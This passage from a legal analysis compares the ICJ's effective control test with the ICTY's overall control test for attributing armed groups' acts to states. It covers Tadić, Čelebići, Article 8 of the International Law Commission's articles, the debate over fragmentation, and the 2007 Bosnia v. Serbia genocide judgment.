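For organised armed groups, the standard is overall control. The state must finance, train, equip or otherwise support the group, and it must also have a role in organising, coordinating or planning its military actions. It need not plan every operation, choose the targets or give any instructions about the crimes. To show that money, weapons and training are not enough by themselves, the judges cited the history of national liberation movements such as the Palestine Liberation Organization and the African National Congress. Some states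 had given these movements bases and military aid, but even the states fighting the movements did not attribute the movements' acts to these supporters.

The third standard covers people who in fact act as part of a state's structure, with or without instructions. After the Second World War, a British military court tried staff of the Belsen concentration camp along with several Polish inmates whom the camp's administrators had given authority over other prisoners. The prosecutor argued that the Poles had made themselves as responsible as the SS, and the court convicted most of the civilians among the accused. Pieter Menten, a Dutchman, wore a German uniform and interpreted for a German special unit while it was killing civilians in Poland in 1941. In 1978 the Dutch Court of Cassation accepted that he could count as a functionary of the enemy.

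The overall control test would probably have changed the result in Nicaragua, because the ICJ had accepted that American advisers collaborated closely in planning some of the contras' operations. Oddly, the ICTY cited Nicaragua as evidence that financial and military help is not enough, even though it was rejecting the test behind that result.

The judges' guidance on evidence is difficult to apply. They called for more extensive and compelling proof of control where the controlling state is not the state where the fighting takes place. They also said that control may be easier to establish where the controlling state is a neighbour trying to gain territory through the forces it controls. Yugoslavia fitted both descriptions. Wanting a neighbour's land is relevant evidence because it gives a state a motive to direct a militia there, but the judges did not explain how a court should weigh that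 motive against the need for stronger proof.

### Was the Bosnian Serb army under overall control?

The appeal judges kept the trial court's findings of fact and applied the new test to them. Former Yugoslav officers with no Bosnian background had moved into the Bosnian Serb army, and Belgrade paid that army's officers. The two armies had identical structures and ranks. Parts of the Yugoslav army kept fighting in Bosnia and gave the Bosnian Serbs critical combat support. The Bosnian Serb headquarters was in regular contact with Belgrade and pursued military goals that Belgrade had set. The judges concluded that Yugoslavia had taken part in directing, coordinating and supervising the Bosnian Serb army's operations, as well as supplying it.

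The Appeals Chamber thought the trial majority had wrongly taken the division of the Yugoslav army at face value. In its view, Yugoslavia had divided the army to appear to comply with the Security Council while keeping its forces in Bosnia. If judges accepted such arrangements, a government could escape responsibility through "a superficial restructuring" of the forces it sponsored. The Chamber also rejected the demand for proof of orders overriding the local commander, because two armies with the same aims would rarely have needed them.

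The judges looked for confirmation in the negotiations that ended the war. In August 1994 Yugoslavia had cut political and economic relations with the Bosnian Serbs and closed the border to most goods. In August 1995 the Bosnian Serb leaders agreed to form a joint delegation with Yugoslavia for the peace talks at Dayton, with three members from each side. Slobodan Milošević, the president of Serbia, led the delegation and had the casting vote. Yugoslavia's foreign minister then signed a military undertaking on the Bosnian Serbs' behalf, and Yugoslavia promised to make sure they kept it.

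The judges accepted that an agreement made in 1995 could not directly prove who controlled an army in 1992. The agreement is weaker evidence than they made it sound. In an August 1994 referendum, shortly after the border closed, Bosnian Serbs voted overwhelmingly against the international peace plan, and their leaders did not accept Milošević's casting vote for another year. Belgrade clearly had great leverage over the Bosnian Serbs, but they resisted it for some time.

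The evidence from 1992 is much stronger, and the judges said that the two forces were not genuinely separate armies. If they were right, the case did not depend on a loose test, and McDonald had already reached the same result under effective control. The judges nonetheless adopted a rule that also covers states with much weaker ties to a militia.

The judges still had to decide whether the victims were protected persons, since the victims and Tadić were all Bosnian. They reasoned that soldiers acting for Yugoslavia had held the victims, which put them in the hands of a state whose nationality they did not have. The judges added that even if everyone involved had still shared the old Yugoslav nationality in mid-1992, allegiance mattered more than formal citizenship. The victims owed Yugoslavia no allegiance and received no diplomatic protection from it.

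The appeal judges found Tadić guilty on six grave breaches counts that the trial judges had rejected only because they thought the law did not apply. They also convicted him on three counts over the killing of five men in the village of Jaskići, because they disagreed with the trial judges about the evidence. According to the case record in ICTY's *Prosecutor v. Dusko Tadic (Appeal Judgement)* (1999), the trial court resentenced him in November 1999 and the appeal judges ruled on the new sentence in January 2000. Tadić was sentenced to 20 years and was free by July 2008.

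### Judge Shahabuddeen's objection

Mohamed Shahabuddeen, who presided over the appeal, agreed that the war was international and that the trial majority had set too high a standard. But he saw no need for the tribunal to challenge the ICJ to reach those conclusions, and he reserved his position on overall control.

In his separate opinion, Shahabuddeen started from the Fourth Geneva Convention, on civilians, which applies to any armed conflict between states that are parties to it. An armed conflict involves a use of force, so the tribunal only had to ask whether Yugoslavia was using force against Bosnia through the Bosnian Serb army. Whether Yugoslavia was responsible for that army's crimes was a separate question, because a state can use force without violating the laws of war. Shahabuddeen thought the 1986 judgment had already answered the first question, because the ICJ had treated arming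 and training the contras as a use of force. Yugoslavia had done at least as much by creating, training, equipping and maintaining the Bosnian Serb army.

Shahabuddeen's approach would have let the ICTY convict Tadić without contradicting the ICJ, which is a considerable advantage, but it could also make many wars international. If arming and training rebels is a use of force, and any use of force between states is an armed conflict, then a government that sends rifles and instructors over a border is at war with its neighbour even if it has no say in the fighting. Yet the ICJ had called the conflict between the contras and the Nicaraguan government internal. Shahabuddeen answered that the contras were also fighting on their own behalf, but that leaves open how to tell when a group is fighting for its sponsor.

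His argument is also not enough to support the convictions. It shows that Yugoslavia and Bosnia were at war, but a grave breach also requires a victim in the hands of the foreign state. Most of Tadić's victims were in the hands of Bosnian Serbs. To treat them as Yugoslavia's captives, the judges needed a rule connecting the captors to Yugoslavia, and it is hard to see how they could have found one without asking whether Yugoslavia controlled the captors.

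The tribunal replied, as Cassese did again in 2007, that the laws of war contain no control test, so the judges had to borrow one from the law of state responsibility. This is a good answer to the complaint that control was irrelevant, but it does not show that the test for classifying a war must also decide when a state is responsible for a massacre. The judges could have adopted overall control for classification alone and left the ICJ's test in place for attribution, and the ICJ later suggested that such a division was possible. The division makes some sense, because classifying a war as international extends the Geneva Conventions' protection to more people, whereas attribution adds to a state's liability.

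### The Čelebići appeal

Defendants from the other side of the war soon challenged the tribunal's position. In 1992 Bosnian Muslim and Bosnian Croat forces detained Serbs at the Čelebići camp in central Bosnia, where guards killed, tortured and sexually assaulted prisoners. A trial court convicted the camp's commander, his deputy and a guard in November 1998. All three appealed, arguing that the war had been internal, which would defeat the grave breaches charges against them.

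The Čelebići trial judges, who ruled eight months before the Tadić appeal judgment, did not use the effective control test. They described the ICJ as "a very different judicial body," asked whether Yugoslavia's control over the Bosnian Serb forces had continued after May 1992, and found that it had. For a time, then, ICTY trial judges disagreed about whether Yugoslavia still controlled that army.

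In *Prosecutor v Zejnil Delalic, Zdravko Mucic, Hazim Delic and Esad Landžo* (2001), the ICTY's appeal judges confirmed the overall control test and found the trial judges' reasoning consistent with it. They applied the rule from an earlier appeal, *Aleksovski*, that appeal judges follow their previous decisions unless there are cogent reasons in the interests of justice not to. They found no such reasons.

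They also described the test in a way that seems to loosen it. They wrote that an army could be under a state's overall control even if it chose its own means and tactics, provided that it took part in a common strategy with that state. They suggested that a state which supports one side of another country's war may be fighting a proxy war, and that the overall control test is meant to detect such intervention. This is quite close to Shahabuddeen's idea, since it treats the test mainly as a way to determine whether one state is using force against another.

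The defendants' most ambitious argument was that the tribunal had no right to depart from the ICJ. Their lawyer called the ICJ essentially the supreme court of the United Nations and warned that conflicting decisions by two courts on the same issue were undesirable. The prosecution replied that ICJ decisions do not strictly bind even the ICJ, so it would be strange if they bound a tribunal with a different jurisdiction.

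The ICTY agreed that consistency matters and that it could not ignore the wider state of international law. But it called itself "an autonomous international judicial body" and held that neither it nor the ICJ ranked above the other. It would take other international courts' decisions into account and could, after careful consideration, reach a different conclusion.

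## The International Law Commission between the two courts (2001 and 2006)

The International Law Commission finished its articles on state responsibility in 2001, two years after the Tadić appeal. It needed a general rule for people who act for a state without being part of it, and two courts had disagreed about how much control the state must have over them. The Commission can draft and explain rules but cannot overrule a court, and its articles are not a treaty. In December 2001 the UN General Assembly took note of the articles, commended them to governments, and left open whether to take further action.

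### The wording of Article 8

Under Article 8, a state is responsible for what a person or group does if they are "in fact acting on the instructions of, or under the direction or control of" the state "in carrying out the conduct" at issue. Instructions, direction and control are alternatives, so a claimant has to prove only one.

Instructions cover the simplest cases, in which a government gives a task to people outside its official structure. The Commission's commentary mentions auxiliaries who never join the army or police, "volunteers" sent into a neighbouring country, and people told to carry out missions abroad. The task need not be something governments normally do. The Commission cited as one authority the 1916 sabotage in New York harbour, which the Tadić judges had also used.

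The Commission discussed direction and control together in its commentary on Article 8 but defined neither. It referred readers to its commentary on Article 17, which deals with one state directing another. There it explained that directing means actually running the conduct, not just suggesting or encouraging it, and that control means domination over the wrongful conduct, not just oversight or influence. For example, a state instructs a militia when it tells the militia to destroy a bridge, and directs it when the state's officers run the attack by radio. Control is harder to illustrate, but it presumably includes the power to decide whether and how the attack goes ahead.

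The words "in carrying out the conduct" in Article 8 mean that the state's instructions, direction or control must relate to the particular act. Suppose a foreign ministry directs a militia's border patrols, and some of the militia's members rob a bank. The ministry did not direct the robbery, so Article 8 does not make it the state's act. The Commission wrote that the state must have directed or controlled the specific operation, and that the conduct must have been "an integral part of that operation".

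The commentary's requirement that the state direct or control the specific operation is much closer to the ICJ's test than to the ICTY's, since overall control requires no link between the state and any particular operation. A defender of Tadić could reply that soldiers in a tightly run army are under their sponsor's control in everything they do on duty. Article 8 leaves room for that argument because its text contains neither "effective" nor "overall", but the argument is much harder to reconcile with the commentary.

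The Commission also helped clarify whether a state must control the crime itself or only the operation in which it happens, which the 1986 judgment had left unclear. Suppose CIA officers had run a contra attack on a town from start to finish and had told the fighters to spare their prisoners, but the fighters shot the prisoners anyway. According to the commentary, a state is responsible for acts committed under its effective control even if those committing them ignored particular instructions. On that view, the United States could be responsible for the shooting without having ordered it, whereas Cassese thought the ICJ's test required such an order.

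A state that gives instructions without controlling the operation is less likely to be responsible for unlawful acts than one that controls it. The Commission wrote that a state which gives lawful instructions to outsiders does not generally take on the risk that the outsiders will carry them out unlawfully. The Tadić judges had seemed stricter in their example of a private detective who mistreats the diplomat he is guarding. The Commission would first ask whether the mistreatment was "really incidental to the mission" or clearly went beyond it.

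The commentary treats incidental conduct in two opposite ways. Its discussion of excesses attributes conduct that is incidental to the mission to the state, but a few paragraphs earlier it excludes conduct that was only "incidentally or peripherally associated" with an operation and escaped the state's control. The Commission probably meant to separate wrongs that arise from the mission from wrongs that merely happen alongside it. That distinction is sensible, but a court would still have to decide how it applies to a looted house or a beaten prisoner.

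### How the Commission dealt with Tadić

The commentary describes both judgments and notes that the ICTY disapproved the ICJ's approach. It responds that "the legal issues and the factual situation" in the two cases were different, because the ICTY was dealing with the criminal responsibility of individuals and had to decide which rules of war applied, not whether a state was responsible. The Commission cites Judge Shahabuddeen, a member of the tribunal who had made the same objection.

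The Commission was right about what the ICTY had to decide, but the appeal judges had insisted that the same test must also govern state responsibility, and the Commission did not explain why they were wrong. Its distinction gives later courts a reason to treat the ICTY's statements about state responsibility as unnecessary to the result, but it does not show that those statements were mistaken.

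The facts also differed, since the Bosnian Serb army had come out of Yugoslavia's army, while the contras had not come out of the American one. This could explain why only one group was under a state's control, but not why the two courts applied different tests, because the ICTY thought the ICJ's test itself was wrong.

The Commission concluded that whether a state controlled conduct closely enough for attribution is "a matter for appreciation in each case". This is true, since every test of control depends on the facts, but it does not specify what a judge should look for. Two judges could agree on every payment, order and delivery of weapons and still disagree about attribution if one required proof of control over the operation and the other did not.

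Article 8 did not settle the dispute. Its text requires a connection with the particular conduct, and two passages in the commentary explain that connection in terms close to the ICJ's effective control test. But the Commission did not explicitly choose between the tests, and it never said that overall control could not satisfy Article 8. It seems to have leaned towards the ICJ while leaving the final decision to the courts. That was understandable for a body whose main task is to state existing law, since the practice behind both tests was thin and Bosnia's case at the ICJ was still pending. The Court relied on Article 8 when it decided that case in 2007.

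### Guillaume's warnings

Gilbert Guillaume, the French judge who was president of the ICJ, was more concerned about the ICTY's decision. He told the General Assembly in October 2000 that the growing number of international courts created a serious risk of conflicting case law, and used Tadić as his example (*Address by H.E. Judge Gilbert Guillaume*, 2000). He said that the ICTY had disregarded the ICJ's case law and widened the circumstances in which a state could be responsible for its actions abroad. He considered the "contradiction" clear evidence of a danger to the cohesion of international law, whatever one thought of the result.

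He gave the Assembly's legal committee a fuller account the next day, in a speech titled *The Proliferation of International Judicial Bodies* (Guillaume, 2000). He accepted that new courts partly met real needs, such as expertise in trade or the law of the sea and access for people who cannot sue at the ICJ. But he thought they also brought dangers. Claimants could shop for the court most likely to favour them, and courts might adjust their decisions to attract more cases. Two courts could give contradictory judgments in the same dispute. Courts could also interpret the same rule differently in separate cases, especially if they specialised and tended to favour their own field.

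Tadić illustrates only the last of these. It showed that a court could examine an ICJ ruling on a general rule, openly reject it and face no consequences. The case did not involve forum shopping, because Bosnia could not sue Yugoslavia at the ICTY and Tadić had not chosen to be tried there. Nor did the ICTY contradict an ICJ order, because the two judgments concerned different wars and different parties.

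Guillaume wanted governments to ask whether an existing court could do the work before they created a new one. He also wanted judges to follow each other's decisions more closely and keep up a regular dialogue, but he doubted this would be enough. Making the ICJ a court of appeal from the others would require strong political will, and he was not sure states had it. He therefore favoured a proposal his predecessor, Stephen Schwebel, had made to the General Assembly in 1999, that other international courts should seek advisory opinions from the ICJ on difficult points of general law. Since those courts cannot ask the ICJ directly, the Security Council or the Assembly would ask for them. Guillaume compared this to the European Community, where national courts refer questions of Community law to the European Court of Justice.

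Guillaume thought the ICTY could already have done this, because the Security Council had created it and could have asked on its behalf. He suggested that a request might have been more appropriate in 1995, when Tadić's lawyers challenged the tribunal's legality. The tribunal had decided that question itself, and Guillaume found it hard to see how it could have ruled against itself and signed "its own death warrant".

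He had a point about 1995, but the procedure would have been awkward in the 1999 appeal. The defendant would have had to wait in custody while a political body decided whether to ask the question and the ICJ then considered it. The ICJ would also have been advising on how to judge Yugoslavia's control over the Bosnian Serb army while Bosnia was suing Yugoslavia before it. Its advisory opinion would not have been binding, although a tribunal that had asked for one would have found it very hard to ignore.

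The ICJ also stood to gain from Guillaume's proposal, which would have made it the central authority on general international law. In the same address in which he complained about Tadić, he asked the Assembly for more money. His court had 61 registry staff and a budget of slightly over $10 million a year, while the ICTY had about 800 staff and nearly $100 million. These interests are a reason to examine his proposal carefully, but the two courts did contradict each other.

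A year later, Guillaume (2001) repeated the warning and the remedy in *Speech by H.E. Judge Gilbert Guillaume*, this time without mentioning Tadić. He noted that the Court's presidents had raised the issue with the Assembly every year for six years.

### The case for many courts

Many international lawyers thought the alarm was exaggerated. In 1998 Jonathan Charney, an American professor whose work Guillaume cited, lectured at the Hague Academy on whether multiple tribunals threatened international law. He compared how different tribunals treated core subjects, including treaties and state responsibility, and found that they broadly agreed. He gave these lectures before the Tadić appeal, so they can't show whether courts would agree on control, but they do suggest that open conflict was unusual. Guillaume's speech also suggests this, since he counted about 15 ICJ judgments that referred to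 other courts' decisions and gave only two examples of conflicting case law.

Rosalyn Higgins, a British judge at the ICJ, also opposed the remedy. She thought that advisory opinions for other tribunals would restore an old order and ignore why states had set up specialised bodies. Those bodies had experts in increasingly complex subjects, heard individuals as well as states, and could respond quickly.

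Others denied that having many courts meant a divided legal system. Legal Anthology's *Fragmentation or Unification* summarises Georges Abi-Saab's argument that different tribunals can belong to a single legal order and derive their legitimacy from it. International law had also never had a single judge. States relied entirely on arbitration until 1920, and nobody then proposed to put arbitrators under the new permanent court. The comparison with national law is of limited help, though, because even independent national tribunals operate in relation to a regular court structure, which the ICJ and the ICTY lacked. A commentary called *International Legal Pluralism* went further, arguing that international law was becoming pluralist rather than fragmenting, and that this could strengthen its rules and institutions.

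The dispute over control gives these writers a fairly good example. The ICTY's evidence against effective control was weaker than the tribunal claimed, but it forced a discussion of state practice that the ICJ had skipped in 1986. If the ICTY had asked for an advisory opinion, the ICJ might have repeated its test, leaving states certain about a rule that nobody had properly examined.

But a government deciding whether to fund a rebel group needs to know whether current law would make it responsible for the group's crimes, and a debate between judges, however productive, is little help. Whether the benefits of the debate outweigh this uncertainty probably depends on how long the disagreement lasts and whether anyone ends up bound by both answers.

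### The 2006 study of fragmentation

The Commission took up the wider issue while Guillaume was giving his speeches. In 2000 it added "Risks ensuing from the fragmentation of international law" to its long-term programme. In 2002 it set up a study group and gave the topic a milder title, which referred to difficulties arising from the law's "diversification and expansion". The main result was a long study by the group's chairman, the Finnish lawyer Martti Koskenniemi.

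In the study, Koskenniemi (2006), in *Fragmentation of International Law*, defined a conflict broadly, as a situation in which two rules or principles suggest different ways of dealing with a problem. He then separated three kinds of conflict involving general and special law:

| Kind of conflict | Koskenniemi's example |
|---|---|
| Two institutions interpret the same general rule differently | The ICJ in Nicaragua and the ICTY in Tadić, on control |
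| An institution makes an exception to the general rule for its own field | The European Court of Human Rights, on states' reservations to human rights treaties |
| Two specialised fields apply different principles | The World Trade Organization's appeal body declined to treat the precautionary principle of environmental law as binding in trade law |

Koskenniemi put Tadić in the first row because the ICTY had tried to replace effective control altogether, rather than offer overall control as an exception or as a special rule for the Yugoslav war. This description was more candid than the Commission's in 2001, which had stressed the differences between the two cases. In a footnote, however, Koskenniemi acknowledged that some commentators distinguished the cases on their facts, which would mean that the rules did not conflict. He allowed that his own reading might not be correct, and he declined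 to say which court was right.

To show why such a disagreement matters, Koskenniemi imagined two institutions applying the general law on title to territory. One decides that a piece of land belongs to state A, and the other that it belongs to state B. Neither state could then be confident that outsiders would recognise its exercise of authority there. He objected to such disagreements because states cannot plan if they cannot predict how institutions will react, and are not equal before the law if their rights depend on which institution hears the case.

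The objection about planning applies directly to states that support armed groups. The objection about equality was still mostly hypothetical for the control tests, because the ICTY could not hold states liable. It would become a practical problem only if a body that could hear claims against states adopted the overall control test for attribution.

Most of the study is about techniques lawyers can use when rules conflict. A special rule may displace a general one, a later treaty may displace an earlier one, and a few rules rank above all others. Lawyers should also interpret rules in light of the surrounding law and try to make them compatible. Koskenniemi thought these techniques were good enough that the fragmentation of the law's substance did not pose "any very serious danger to legal practice".

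The tools help very little with Nicaragua and Tadić. Overall control was not a special rule, a later judgment does not repeal an earlier one as a later treaty can, and the ICTY had denied that either court ranked above the other. The remaining option is harmonisation, which means reading the two judgments as compatible. The Commission had tried this in 2001 by treating them as answers to different questions. Koskenniemi quoted a warning that harmonisation can resolve apparent conflicts but not genuine ones. The conflict here is only apparent if we look just at what the ICTY needed to decide, but it is genuine if we take the court's reasoning at face value.

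Koskenniemi had already placed this kind of disagreement, strictly speaking, outside the study. The Commission had chosen to examine how rules relate to each other and to leave relations between courts to the courts themselves. Its study group later confirmed this choice and said it wanted a result of practical value to lawyers in foreign ministries and international organisations. It therefore proposed no hierarchy of courts, right of appeal or system of advisory opinions. The reassuring conclusion about legal practice concerned special and general rules, so it did not really answer Guillaume's complaint about Tadić.

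The group also produced 42 shorter conclusions, which the Commission took note of in 2006, according to a United Nations history of the project. When the General Assembly's legal committee considered the Commission's work that year, a speaker recalled the fear that the unity of international law was under threat. The speaker said the results gave hope that this "may not be entirely the case", according to a United Nations press account.

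Koskenniemi saw only two remedies for conflicting interpretations. States could adopt a new law that settled the point, or the institutions could coordinate their future case law. States had shown little interest in writing a more precise rule on control. By the time the Commission finished its work that summer, the ICJ had heard oral arguments in Bosnia's case, and the judges had to decide what to do about Tadić.

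## Bosnia v. Serbia (2007): the ICJ keeps its test

In July 1995 the Bosnian Serb army captured Srebrenica, a town in eastern Bosnia that the United Nations had declared a safe area, and killed more than 7,000 Bosnian Muslims. Bosnia had been suing Yugoslavia at the International Court of Justice (ICJ) since March 1993, and the massacre became the most important part of its case. The case was the first in which one state sued another for breaching the 1948 Genocide Convention (Morgan-Foster and Savoie, *World Court finds Serbia Responsible for Breaches of Genocide Convention*, 2007). The ICJ issued its judgment, *Application of the Convention on the Prevention and Punishment of the Crime* (2007), almost fourteen years after Bosnia filed the case. By then Serbia was the only defendant, because Montenegro had left their joint state in 2006.

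The Genocide Convention defines genocide as killing, or certain other acts, with the specific intent to destroy a national, ethnic, racial or religious group in whole or in part. The International Court of Justice's *Summary of the Judgment of 26 February 2007* (2007) explains that the Convention was the only basis for the Court's jurisdiction, so the judges could not rule on war crimes that fell short of genocide. They held that the Convention forbids states to commit genocide themselves, although its text only requires them to prevent and punish it. They reasoned that it would be paradoxical if a state had to prevent genocide but was free to commit it.

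The limit on jurisdiction made the case much narrower. The Court accepted that Bosnian Muslims had suffered serious atrocities across the country, but it found proof of specific intent, meaning intent to destroy the group, only at Srebrenica. It would infer that intent from a pattern of atrocities only if nothing else could explain the pattern, and the Bosnian Serb leaders had adopted war aims in 1992 that they could achieve by expelling people. The judges therefore had to decide whether killings over a few days in July 1995 were attributable to Yugoslavia. The ICTY's finding in Tadić concerned the same army, but in events three years earlier.

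### Organs of Yugoslavia

Serbia would have been responsible if people within Yugoslavia's own state structure had done the killing. The International Court of Justice found no evidence that the Yugoslav army took part in the massacres or that Yugoslav politicians helped plan them, though there was plenty of evidence that the army had joined the fighting in Bosnia in earlier years. The Bosnian Serb army was not part of the state under Yugoslav law either.

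Bosnia replied that the Bosnian Serb army's officers had remained Yugoslav officers. An office in Belgrade, the 30th Personnel Centre, administered some of them, and Bosnia said that Belgrade kept paying their salaries until 2002. Belgrade had also handled the promotion of their commander, Ratko Mladić, in June 1994. Serbia described this as paperwork for a promotion that the Bosnian Serbs had already decided on. The Court was not satisfied that Mladić was among the officers the Centre administered, and it thought this would not have been enough anyway. The president of Republika Srpska, the Bosnian Serbs' self-declared state, appointed the officers to their commands, and they answered to its politicians. The same salaries had counted towards overall control in Tadić, but they were weaker evidence of whose authority the officers exercised, which was the Court's question in 2007.

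The parties also disputed the status of the Scorpions, a paramilitary unit. In June 2005 a Belgrade television channel showed a video of them murdering six Muslim prisoners at Trnovo, near Srebrenica. Bosnia produced two intercepted messages that described the unit as part of Serbia's interior ministry. The Court gave the messages little weight because Bosnian Serb police officials had sent them and had not addressed them to Belgrade. It added that if a state lends a unit to another authority, the unit's acts for that authority are not the state's acts.

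Vice-President Al-Khasawneh disagreed in his *Dissenting Opinion*. He saw no reason to doubt how a police official described the unit to his own superior, and he noted that nobody had shown that Yugoslavia lent the Scorpions to anyone. He seems right on both points. But winning this argument would not have helped Bosnia much, because the Court doubted that the killings at Trnovo were part of the Srebrenica genocide. A general also testified that paramilitaries from Serbia would have been under Mladić's command.

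Less than two weeks after the broadcast, the ministers of Serbia and Montenegro declared that the Srebrenica killers had represented neither republic, only "an undemocratic regime of terror and death". Bosnia called this an admission. The Court considered it a political statement, since the same government was denying responsibility in the case at the time. Al-Khasawneh read it as a new government acknowledging its predecessor's crimes. That would have mattered a great deal, because a state remains responsible for what its former governments did. He is probably right about which regime the ministers meant, but because they denied that the killers represented Serbia, their statement is weak evidence of a link between the two.

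### Complete dependence

Bosnia next argued that Republika Srpska, its army and several paramilitary groups were Yugoslav organs in all but name. The Court agreed that this was possible in principle, because if it looked only at a group's legal status, states could escape responsibility by acting through bodies whose independence was fictitious. The ICTY had raised the same concern when it warned against superficial restructuring. But the Court said that treating an outside group as an organ must be exceptional and requires complete dependence, meaning that the group is merely the state's instrument.

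The judges applied this test to July 1995 and found that the Bosnian Serbs did not meet it. Their political, military and financial ties with Belgrade were still strong, but the two leaderships had disagreed about strategy. This showed that the Bosnian Serbs had "some qualified, but real, margin of independence". The 1994 border closure and the Bosnian Serbs' long resistance to Milošević's peace plans are further evidence of that independence.

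The contras kept fighting after American military aid stopped, and in 1986 the Court counted this against Nicaragua. In 2007 the Court accepted that the Bosnian Serbs could not have carried out their most important military activities without Yugoslav support, but it found no complete dependence. Apparently, a group can depend on a state for nearly everything it fights with and still fall outside the test because its leaders make some decisions of their own. Few armed groups are likely to meet this standard. It also gives a government that wants to be able to deny responsibility a reason to leave the group's commanders a little freedom.

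### Instructions, direction or effective control

The last route was Article 8, which the Court called a rule of customary law and interpreted in light of its 1986 judgment. It stressed that this question was completely separate from dependence. Article 8 can apply to a fairly independent group, but the claimant must then prove that the state gave instructions or exercised effective control "in respect of each operation in which the alleged violations occurred".

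The Court's 2007 wording helps resolve the ambiguity in Nicaragua about whether the state must control the crime itself. The Court quoted the 1986 phrase about directing or enforcing violations, but when it stated the test in its own words, it referred to control over the operation in which the violations happened. That is less strict than Cassese's reading of the 1986 judgment. *New Developments Regarding the Rules of Attribution?* notes the point is still in dispute and reads the International Law Commission as stricter than the Court, because the Commission focused on control over the act.

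Bosnia argued that, for genocide, the judges should look at Yugoslavia's control over the perpetrators' operations as a whole, because genocide can consist of many acts spread over months and a large area. The Court rejected this argument, holding that the rules of attribution do not vary with the nature of the wrong unless states have clearly agreed on a special rule. This follows from the distinction between primary and secondary rules, since the importance of a ban does not change what makes someone's act the act of a state. The Court found no special rule for genocide, in the Convention or elsewhere.

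Bosnia had very little evidence about who directed the killings. No final ICTY judgment had implicated a Yugoslav leader in the Srebrenica genocide, though Bosnia pointed out that the ICTY had not yet had to decide the question. Serbia relied on two reports from 2002, one by the Netherlands Institute for War Documentation and one by the CIA. The Dutch report concluded that Belgrade knew about the planned attack on the town, and recorded that two Western intelligence services thought the July operations were coordinated with Belgrade. But it found no evidence that Yugoslav soldiers or security agents helped prepare the executions, and concluded that everything pointed to a decision by the Bosnian Serb general staff. The CIA thought that Yugoslav soldiers or Serbian security forces might have joined the battle for Srebrenica, but had no similar evidence that they were involved in the massacres.

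These reports help Bosnia more if the relevant operation was the whole attack on Srebrenica, and Serbia more if it was the executions. The Court did not say how to define the operation, but it gave most weight to the parts of the reports about the executions. It had found that members of the Bosnian Serb main staff decided to kill the men only shortly before the killings, which makes it fairly reasonable to treat the executions as a separate operation. Bosnia would probably have lost even if the Court had considered the attack as a whole, because an army can coordinate an attack with a foreign government without being under that government's control.

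Bosnia also tried to show how much power Milošević had over the Bosnian Serbs. On 14 July, during the killings, the European Union's negotiator, Carl Bildt, met him at a hunting lodge outside Belgrade. Milošević apparently agreed to several demands, including access for aid workers and the Red Cross, but claimed that he did not control the matter. Mladić arrived a few hours later, and after Milošević intervened, they seemed to agree in principle. Bosnia's other evidence was mainly the testimony of Lord Owen and the American general Wesley Clark at Milošević's trial. The Court thought this evidence concerned his influence over the Bosnian Serb leaders and did not establish control.

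The Court therefore held that Bosnia had not proved that Yugoslavia ordered the massacres or had effective control over the operations in which they took place. It said all the indications were that some members of the Bosnian Serb main staff had made the decision on their own. It also found that none of the Commission's other attribution rules applied, such as the one for states that later adopt someone's conduct as their own, and concluded that the genocide was not attributable to Serbia.

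### The answer to Tadić

Bosnia had asked the ICJ to use the overall control test. The Court said it had carefully considered the ICTY's reasoning but was "unable to subscribe" to it.

The Court began by noting that the ICTY tried individuals and did not have to rule on state responsibility, so Tadić had addressed an issue "not indispensable" to the ICTY's jurisdiction. The Court attached the utmost importance to the ICTY's findings about the guilt of the people it tried, but not to its views on general international law. The International Law Commission had made a similar distinction in 2001, but the Court was more direct, acknowledging that the ICTY had offered overall control as a rule of state responsibility and rejecting that rule.

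Cassese answered that international courts often have to decide questions outside their own field. The European Court of Human Rights, for example, applies criminal law and national law when a human rights claim depends on them. The ICJ itself relied on concepts from criminal law to decide whether the killings were genocide. Cassese is right that the ICTY was entitled to examine the law of state responsibility. The ICJ's argument shows that it did not have to follow the ICTY, but not that the ICTY was wrong.

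The Court then said that overall control might well be suitable for deciding whether a conflict is international, but it took no position because the case did not require one. This left the ICTY free to keep using the test for that purpose. Cassese thought the Court was making a "gracious concession" to the ICTY while warning it away from wider questions of international law.

The Court also held that logic does not require a single test for both questions, because the involvement that makes a state a party to a war can differ from the involvement that makes it responsible for a particular act during the war. *New Developments Regarding the Rules of Attribution?* similarly finds no conflict between the tests if they apply in different contexts. Cassese objected that the Court had shown only that the tests could differ, and that it should have found practice in which they did. The Court was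 right to reject the ICTY's claim that the conditions must logically be the same. But the law could still use one test for both questions, and logic alone cannot settle whether it does.

The Court's last argument was that overall control stretches the connection between a state's organs and its responsibility "almost to breaking point". It reasoned that a state answers only for its own conduct, which means the conduct of people who act on its behalf. That principle does not settle when an armed group acts on a state's behalf, and supporters of overall control think it does so when the state helps to run its campaign. The Court's own test of complete dependence also makes a state responsible for crimes it never ordered. The Court therefore accepts such responsibility in principle, but thinks overall control is too little control to justify it.

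A judgement like that needs support from what states do and accept, and the Court offered almost none. Cassese called its reasoning circular. The ICJ announced the effective control test in 1986, the Commission adopted it relying on that judgment, and in 2007 the Court cited the Commission's article as evidence of customary law. *New Developments Regarding the Rules of Attribution?* lists five of the judges as members of the Commission during its final years of work on state responsibility. One of the five, Al-Khasawneh, dissented, so membership did not settle how a judge would vote. In the Court's favour, governments could comment on the Commission's drafts and did not ask for a looser standard of control. But they did not endorse the strict one either, so their silence is only weak evidence.

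### The votes

The judges held by thirteen votes to two that Serbia had not committed genocide, and by the same majority that it had not conspired to commit genocide or incited it. Al-Khasawneh and Ahmed Mahiou, the judge Bosnia had appointed for the case, voted against both findings. The judges did not vote separately on overall control. Some of the thirteen may have voted as they did because they thought Bosnia's evidence was too weak, so the result doesn't show that all thirteen rejected Tadić's overall control test.

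The Convention lists complicity as a separate wrong, and the Court cleared Serbia of it by eleven votes to four, with Judges Keith and Bennouna joining the two dissenters. The Court accepted that the killers had used resources that came from Yugoslavia's general policy of support. But it held that complicity requires a state's officials at least to know that the people they are helping have the specific intent to destroy a group. The Bosnian Serb commanders decided on the killings and carried them out in a few days, essentially between 13 and 16 July, and the Court found no conclusive proof that anyone told Belgrade about the decision. The Court did hold, by twelve votes to three, that Serbia had breached its own duty to prevent the genocide.

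### Al-Khasawneh and the shared criminal purpose

Al-Khasawneh thought the majority had applied a test designed for one situation to a very different one. The United States and the contras both wanted to overthrow the Nicaraguan government, and the contras could have pursued that aim by attacking only military targets, so it made sense to ask whether the United States had controlled the crimes. But if a state and an armed group share the aim of committing crimes, he argued, requiring control over both the group and each operation is too strict. States could then carry out criminal policies through others without being directly responsible. He preferred overall control in such cases, and noted that some members of the Commission had also thought the necessary degree of control might vary with the context.

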